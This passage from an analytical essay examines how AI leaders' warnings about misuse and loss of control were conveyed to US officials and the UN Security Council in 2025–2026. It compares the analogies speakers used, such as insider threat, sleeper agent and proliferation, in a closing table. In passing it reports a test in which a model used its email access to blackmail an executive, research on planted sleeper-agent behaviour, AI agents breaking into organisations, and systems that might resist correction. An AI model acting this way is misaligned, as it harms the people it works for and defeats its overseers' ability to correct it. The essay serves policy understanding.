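Capacity also reports that, in a closed session, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition on AI rules. Amodei reportedly wanted limits on the chip trade that would exclude China, and cooperation on the risks he considered most serious, listed as cyber operations, bioterrorism and intelligence. The list omits loss of control, but the omission may be the reporter's, since this is a second-hand summary of a private conversation. If the list is complete, the leaders heard about misuse and rivalry but not about loss of control, which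 Amodei described to diplomats three months later.

### The same danger at the Security Council

On 23 September 2026, Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council. According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*, Amodei warned that AI could help terrorists create biological weapons and that the capabilities of AI models might accelerate "beyond developers' ability to control them". The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks* quotes him as saying that poorly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole".

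Amodei's speech passes most of the tests. He distinguished misuse from loss of control, named the cause of each and conveyed the scale. As a remedy for both, he asked for common standards to test models for "loss of control risks and misuse risks". An official could report all this to his ministry without presenting the danger as a foreign plot. The weak part is "if managed poorly", which leaves out how likely poor management is and whether anyone knows how to manage such systems well, so a diplomat might reasonably have concluded that competent companies would be enough.

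Amodei was far more explicit than Clark had been the year before. But the Council had gathered to discuss AI and international security rather than competition with China, and AI agents had broken into real organisations that summer, so the difference doesn't prove that Anthropic held back in 2025.

Altman is harder to assess because the news reports emphasise different parts of his speech. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports his warning that AI could make decisions people no longer understand or control. Legit.ng's *OpenAI and Anthropic CEOs Warn UN Security Council on Risks* (2026) concentrates on his hope that AI would give people more agency, and on his warning that no person, company or country should use it to "impose their worldview on everyone else". This second warning assumes that somebody does control the AI. A person can reasonably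 hold both fears, but they call for different safeguards, because a rule that stops one company from becoming too powerful won't necessarily keep its systems under human control.

Yeni Şafak's headline shows how easily two risks can be confused. It says the executives warned against "unilateral AI control", which suggests the danger is that one company or country has too much control. But half of Amodei's warning was that nobody might have enough. An official who passes on only the headline will warn his minister about who controls AI, but not that the controls might fail.

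Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs a UN panel on AI, challenged the idea of a race at the same meeting. He told the Council that the companies had chosen to race and that governments shouldn't accept the claim that they were trapped. In 2025 Clark and Beall had both accepted the committee's word "race" and tried to add to it. Questioning the word, as Bengio did, is easier in front of the Security Council than in front of a committee that exists to study competition with China.

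### What each recasting keeps and loses

Speakers in these briefings kept returning to a few familiar comparisons. The blackmail test is close to a textbook insider threat, since the model had legitimate access to the company's email and used what it found there against an executive. "Sleeper agent" comes from counterintelligence, the work of catching foreign spies. It conveys well that a model may pass every test and misbehave later. But in the research Clark described, somebody had planted the behaviour. An official who relies on the comparison will look for whoever planted it, and may not consider that training could produce hidden behaviour nobody wanted.

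Clark also called AI a "proliferation problem", a term from nuclear policy for the spread of weapons to more countries. He gave misuse and unintended behaviour as his two reasons. The term fits misuse well, because more people with access means more chances for somebody to do harm, but it fits unintended behaviour badly, because a system that its developer can't control is dangerous before it spreads. Thomas Mahnken, a defence strategist who testified beside Clark, pointed out another limit. Export controls had slowed the spread of nuclear weapons because a small number of people held a well-defined set of technologies. But private companies in many countries work on AI, and anyone can download some of the models.

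The table also includes "accident", because Clark used it and because it sounds more neutral than the others.

| Recasting | What it keeps | What it loses or adds | A sentence that would repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider threat | A system with legitimate access acts against orders | Loses the scale, and may add a foreign paymaster | "Nobody has to recruit it, and a far more capable one could kill a great many people." |
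| Counterintelligence | Good behaviour in tests may not last | Adds an enemy who planted the behaviour, and loses the scale | "Training might produce this without anyone planting it, and in a far more capable system it could be catastrophic." |
| Proliferation | The danger of misuse grows as more people get capable systems | Loses the danger from a single system in its developer's hands | "Even the most responsible owner might be unable to control it." |
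| Rivalry | The urgency, and a reason to guard chips and models | Replaces the cause with a rival's lead, assumes the winner stays in control, and favours haste | "If nobody can control it, the country that builds it first may lose too." |
| Accident | Nobody intended the harm, and no enemy is needed | Loses the chance that the system resists correction, and usually the scale | "It may work around whatever you do to stop it, and the worst case is far worse than an ordinary accident." |
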